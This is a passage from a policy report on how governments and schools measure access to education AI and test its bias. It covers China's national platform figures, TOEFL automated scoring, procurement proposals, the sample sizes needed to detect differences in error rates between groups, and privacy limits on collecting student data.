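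The US order requires the Secretary of Labor to set one kind of numerical target, for how many young people take part in AI courses funded by certain federal grants. The order names no disadvantaged group, so a programme could meet its target entirely with students from well-off suburbs.

England's standards are the most revealing case because the Department for Education readily asks for other measurements. Products for students should record how long each student uses them and how often students get the software to do their thinking for them. They should also detect signs of distress, including "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour", and alert the school's safeguarding lead when necessary. Like a dropout alert, a distress detector raises false alarms and misses some students who need help, and it could easily misread a student who writes in a second language. The standards refer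 suppliers to the Equality Act but do not require them to compare the detector's errors between groups.

The government's EdTech Testbeds will try out products in real schools. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the programme would evaluate the products' effect on workload, learner outcomes and inclusion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). If the evaluators break down learner outcomes by group, England will have some of the figures its standards don't require.

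The pattern extends beyond these six documents. In *Governing AI in Education*, Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues compared policies, laws and technical standards from UNESCO, the OECD, UNICEF, the EU and other international bodies. They found broad agreement on human rights, transparency and the protection of children's data, but a persistent lack of education-specific indicators for monitoring.

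### What China's national platform reports

China has published far more figures than most countries, and nearly all of them concern access. Its National Smart Education Platform, which opened in 2022, offers free courses, teaching materials and AI tools. By April 2025 it had over 164 million registered users and 61.3 billion page views, according to the Ministry of Education. Every school had an internet connection by the end of 2020. Six rounds of holiday training since 2022 involved 83.84 million teachers. That is several times the number of teachers in the country, so the ministry must have counted many more than once.

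None of these totals separates rural users from urban ones. A city student who opens the platform every evening adds more to the page views than a village student who logs in once a term. The totals could therefore rise quickly while the gap between the two students widened.

The most specific figures on rural schools come from a pilot in which university teachers and students use the platform to help schools that cannot teach the whole national curriculum. It has provided more than 10,000 hours of lessons to 252 rural schools with 60,000 students, which the ministry describes as "effectively alleviating teacher shortages". That comes to about 40 hours per school, or one hour a week for a school year. A weekly hour of music or English is valuable to a school with no teacher for the subject, but the ministry does not report how many teachers these schools lacked before or after the pilot,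 or how much their students learned.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, a report by a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, explains why a connected school may still have little access. The national standard is one computer for every 15 students, and a 2024 review of research found that rural areas were 8.5 million computers short. One school in Gansu province, which counts as a success in the national figures, reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees to meet the connection requirement and had nothing left for maintenance.

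China has had this problem before. In the early 2000s, central and local governments spent nearly 2 billion yuan on DVD players, satellite receivers and internet equipment for rural pilot schools, but left the schools to pay for training and repairs. According to ChinaTalk, officials met their targets and much of the equipment then fell into disuse.

The ministry has recognised the weakness of counting equipment, and its white paper describes a shift since 2024 from "coverage" to "effect". Its progress reports have been slower to change. When the ministry presented the action plan to the press in April 2026, an official listed more than 1,000 courses on the platform, 23 AI models for education and pilots in more than 30 provinces, cities and universities, as 陈 (2026) reported in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*.

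Much less is known about the effect on rural students. ChinaTalk accepts that computer-assisted learning has had some benefits for students in China, so the platform may well be helping. However, the white paper gives no exam results for the 60,000 students in the pilot or for similar students outside it. Outside researchers cannot easily measure the effect themselves, because every academic ChinaTalk interviewed said fieldwork in rural schools had become hard.

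City students have AI tutors too, so a clear improvement in rural students' results would not show that the gap had narrowed. In 2025, 85% of Shanghai's candidates in the national entrance exam got into four-year universities, compared with 32% in Anhui, a poorer province. This is partly because universities reserve places for local students, which no software can change. A fair test of the platform would therefore compare what rural and urban students learn over time.

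The ministry could still run such a test. If more rural schools want the pilot lessons than it can serve next year, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare test scores in the schools that won places with scores in those that didn't. This would cost little beyond the tests themselves, and a lottery is also a fair way to allocate the limited places.

### The case for counting access

Access is still worth measuring, because a student with no connection gets no help from education AI, accurate or not. One in three people in the world still has trouble getting online, according to UN DESA's *UNESCO's Digital Learning Week 2025*. For their schools, measuring access should come before comparing error rates.

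A ministry can also control access directly. It can order a cable and check within weeks that it works, whereas exam results depend on families, teachers and local jobs, and may take years to change. Officials who have to answer for exam results may concentrate on the students whose results are easiest to improve, while those who have to connect every school cannot leave out the remote ones. China's push for universal connection reached islands, deserts and high plateaus that officials might have ignored if their target had been based on average results.

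Under an access target, even a faulty system counts as progress. The hypothetical marker put 50 of the county's best village essays in too low a band. If nine similar counties also buy it, the province's report would show a tenfold rise in village students with access to AI feedback, but not the rise in wrongly marked essays from 50 to 500.

A ministry can measure both access and accuracy. It could count the schools with a working connection and enough devices until most have them, and start measuring errors as soon as software begins to affect marks, placement or discipline. Many Chinese schools already use AI to mark essays, so it is time to measure errors there, even if other schools still lack access.

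### Programmes that measure bias

The best example of testing that led to a change comes from the TOEFL, where ETS had software replace one of the two people who scored each essay. A 2012 study that Baker and colleagues describe found that the software scored native speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Spanish lower than other test-takers, relative to human scores. ETS then changed its procedure so that a second person also scores the essay if the first person and the software differ substantially. If the two people agree, ETS discards the software's score.

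The new procedure corrects large errors in individual essays. It is less useful against a small bias that affects a whole group, because a consistent half-point penalty might never be large enough to bring in the second person. Still, ETS had most of what the seven tests require. It knew the test-takers' first languages, had human scores to compare with the software's, and could change the scoring when it found a problem.

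Two of the other cases Baker and colleagues describe began with someone comparing groups and also ended in improvements. A Chilean university's dropout model performed worse for women and for students from private schools, and researchers used several fairness techniques to make its performance more equal. Software that detected boredom and frustration in an online learning program worked less well for rural American students until researchers built a separate model for them.

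Few schools could do this work themselves, so some organisations want to certify products for them. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, has offered a certification called *Prioritizing Racial Equity in AI Design* since 2022. Baker and colleagues cite it as an attempt to reduce bias more systematically, but they report no error rates for certified products. As its name suggests, the certification concerns how companies design their products, and careful design makes equal error rates more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

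A certificate also shows only whether a product passed. A school choosing between two certified dropout alert systems would want to know which groups the certifier compared, how large the gaps between them were and which version of the product it tested. *Modernizing AI Analysis in Education Contexts* (Whitmer and Beiting, 2024), a policy proposal, would have independent evaluators run a series of fairness checks before certifying a product. If the evaluators published the figures with the certificate, schools could weigh the errors that mattered most to them.

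Automated marking already has a common benchmark. Evaluators take the difference between a group's average software and human scores and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Whitmer and Beiting report that a result above 0.15 usually counts as a sign of possible bias. If essays are marked out of 100 and the standard deviation is 12 marks, the threshold is a difference of 1.8 marks.

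The six policy documents lack this kind of definite threshold, though it has limits. Errors can cancel out in an average. A marker that gave weak village essays three marks too many and strong ones three too few could score zero, the best possible result, and the best village students would still miss the top band. The benchmark also treats human scores as correct. Whitmer and Beiting add that developers need more guidance on what to do when a product exceeds 0.15.

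### Writing tests into school purchasing

Purchasing rules can supply the consequence, because a vendor that fails the test loses the sale. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) made six proposals, mostly for American states:

- set statewide rules for buying AI
- require an impact assessment for high-risk systems
- ban or strictly limit predictive-policing software in schools
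- monitor how products perform after purchase and respond to incidents
- help districts with technical questions and hold vendors to account
- train superintendents and other senior administrators

The Federation of American Scientists argues that many districts cannot evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate contracts that protect students from bias. It describes purchases that went badly wrong. Los Angeles hired a start-up that misused student data, and an AI security camera in a Baltimore County school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

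States can use these powers without waiting for Congress. This matters more now than when the proposals appeared, because their legal argument rests partly on disparate impact and on the 2024 federal guidance on AI, which the government has since withdrawn. A state can refuse to buy an inaccurate product even if the inaccuracy is legal.

An impact assessment is of little use if vendors can choose their own metrics, as universities could have done under Colorado's 2024 act. A useful purchasing rule would specify the comparison. A rule for dropout alerts, for example, could require vendors to report false positive and false negative rates for each large ethnic group, for boys and girls, and for students with and without disabilities, measured on the version for sale.

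It would also need to cover updates. If a vendor passes the test in May and replaces its language model in September, it is no longer selling the product that was tested. Monitoring after purchase, the fourth proposal, could address this if the contract required the vendor to repeat the comparison and allowed the district to end the contract if the results were worse.

### Why one school cannot test alone

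Even with a clear metric and full access to its records, a school usually has too few students to measure a difference between groups reliably. Suppose a dropout alert wrongly flags 10% of the students in one group who would have stayed in school, and 15% in another. To detect that difference reliably, the school would need about 686 such students in each group.

The figure depends on two conventional choices. The 5% level means that if the true rates were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. Power of 80% means that it would find a real difference of this size four times out of five. These choices give the multipliers 1.960 and 0.842 in the standard formula, where 0.125 is the average of the two rates:

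n = (1.960 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85))² ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 686

In the hypothetical college of 1,000 students, 720 students in group A will stay enrolled, but only 160 in group B will. If the alert wrongly flagged 10% of these students in group A and 15% in group B, the college would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. It would probably reach the accurate but misleading conclusion that it had found no evidence of bias.

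Having more students in the larger group helps a little. Here group A has four and a half times as many stayers as group B, so about 400 in group B are enough. The college could reach that number in three years, but the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. Three similar colleges that used the same version could reach it in one year by combining their results.

Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger samples. Telling a 10% rate from a 12.5% rate takes about 2,500 students in each group. The number of students needed also grows with each overlapping group studied, such as Black girls or disabled students who are learning English. Whitmer and Beiting warn that testing every combination soon leaves too few students in each.

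The county's sample is also too small to enforce the three-point limit in its apparently complete goal. Of its 1,000 essays, only 300 by town students and 200 by village students deserve the top band. That is enough to confirm a gap as large as 10% against 25%. But if the company fixed the marker so that it underrated exactly 10% of each group's essays on average, the village students' rate would still be more than three points higher by chance about one time in seven. The company would then lose its contract even though its product was fair. The county should test more essays, perhaps together with its neighbours, or set a limit that allows for chance.

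Someone also has to establish which students the system should not flag. This is fairly easy for an AI-writing detector, because essays from before ChatGPT were almost certainly written by humans. For an automated exam marker, teachers have to score every essay again. At ten minutes each, 1,372 essays that deserve a pass would take nearly 230 hours, plus the time spent on essays that turn out not to deserve one. For a dropout alert, the school may have to wait years to learn who left, and even then it cannot know who would have left without help.

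A state, an exam board or a large vendor can overcome most of these problems by combining results from hundreds of schools. But the combined average may not apply to a school whose students are unusual. Each school should still check its own records for very large gaps, which show up even in small samples, and look into individual complaints.

### The cost for small vendors

Baker and colleagues propose requiring vendors to publish bias checks once a product has more than a certain number of active users, perhaps 1,000. They expect publication alone to put strong pressure on companies to fix any bias they find. Companies currently have reason not to look for bias or report it, because doing so gives their competitors a sales argument and may attract journalists, regulators and lawsuits.

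A thousand users is a low threshold. If a tenth of them belong to a minority, the vendor has 100 minority students, far fewer than it needs to tell a 10% rate from a 15% rate. A very small vendor might publish a reassuring result only because its sample was too small to reveal the problem. The rule would work better if vendors also had to publish the range of gaps their data could not rule out.

Testing costs about the same for a small product as for a large one. If a proper test cost $50,000, it would add $50 per student for a vendor serving 1,000 students and five cents for a vendor serving a million. Strict requirements could therefore push small companies out of the market and leave schools with fewer products, including fewer designed for groups that large companies neglect. Exempting small vendors avoids that problem but leaves their students unprotected from wrong flags, which are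 just as harmful when the vendor is small.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of suitable tools. Baker and colleagues note that the standard software for finding bias treats data points as interchangeable, but students sit in classes, which belong to schools and districts. If the marker makes similar mistakes throughout a class, 25 essays from that class contain less information than 25 from different classes. Suppose that the village students all attend different schools from the town students, with 25 essays per class and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same class. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, from 686 to about 2,330. A small vendor using a general-purpose tool could miss this and mistake a chance difference for bias.

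Governments could lower the cost by paying for shared tools and test data. Baker and colleagues think even one good toolkit for education would make a substantial difference. Whitmer and Beiting propose a federal centre, independent of vendors, that would advise schools and help set up the certification. Based on similar programmes, they estimate that this kind of support would cost $4 million to $30 million a year, less than a dollar for each American public-school student. They addressed the proposal to the Education Department a month before the change of administration, and the department has since moved away from this kind of work, but a group of states could afford to fund it instead.

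### Privacy rules and bias checks

Data on who the students are is the hardest to share, because of the privacy rules that Baker and colleagues criticise for blocking bias checks. The rules sometimes forbid collecting data on race or disability, but more often they just make it inconvenient. In the United States, a researcher may need parents' consent to study a model if the data include students' race but no consent if they don't, so the easiest course is to leave race out.

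Rules on deleting data can have the same effect. If a model predicts in ninth grade who will finish high school, nobody can count its errors for four years. A vendor that has to delete the predictions after one year can never check them against who graduated.

Baker and colleagues therefore want governments to require the collection of this data, with strong safeguards, and to specify a minimum set of groups to report on. Otherwise a company could report only the groups for which its product works well. They also suggest some protection from liability for companies that fully follow the required security practices, because even a careful company can suffer a breach.

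Privacy advocates can reply that schools and vendors have not earned this trust. Los Angeles's chatbot vendor misused the data it already had. According to ChinaTalk, a journal supervised by China's education ministry reported in 2024 that at least 63% of school students had received spam calls because of data leaks, and that some callers knew exactly where the students were. A student whose disability or ethnic origin is leaked cannot change it like a password. Protecting companies from liability would also shift the losses from a breach onto students, who never chose the software.

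A company could also use the data for something other than looking for bias, such as feeding race into the model as a predictor or selling the records. England's standards, which are meant to prevent this kind of misuse, say that suppliers should not use certain monitoring records for any other purpose. Read strictly, that would also stop a supplier from using the records to check whether its distress alerts were wrong more often for some groups, the problem Baker and colleagues describe.

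These objections are strongest against giving every vendor its own file of sensitive data, which a bias check does not require. The EU's new Article 4a permits the use of such data under strict conditions, and technology can reduce the risk further. Whitmer and Beiting point to SafeInsights, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation that lets researchers analyse student data without seeing the underlying records. For a dropout alert, the vendor could send its predictions to a secure centre that already held students' ethnic origins and results, and the centre would calculate the error rates and return only those.

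Students would still have to trust the centre, but there would be one organisation to inspect instead of hundreds. Small vendors would not need to build their own secure databases, and the centre could combine data from enough schools to reach 686 students in each group. It would still have to withhold results for very small groups, where a percentage might identify a child. For those students, schools would have to rely on individual review and complaints.
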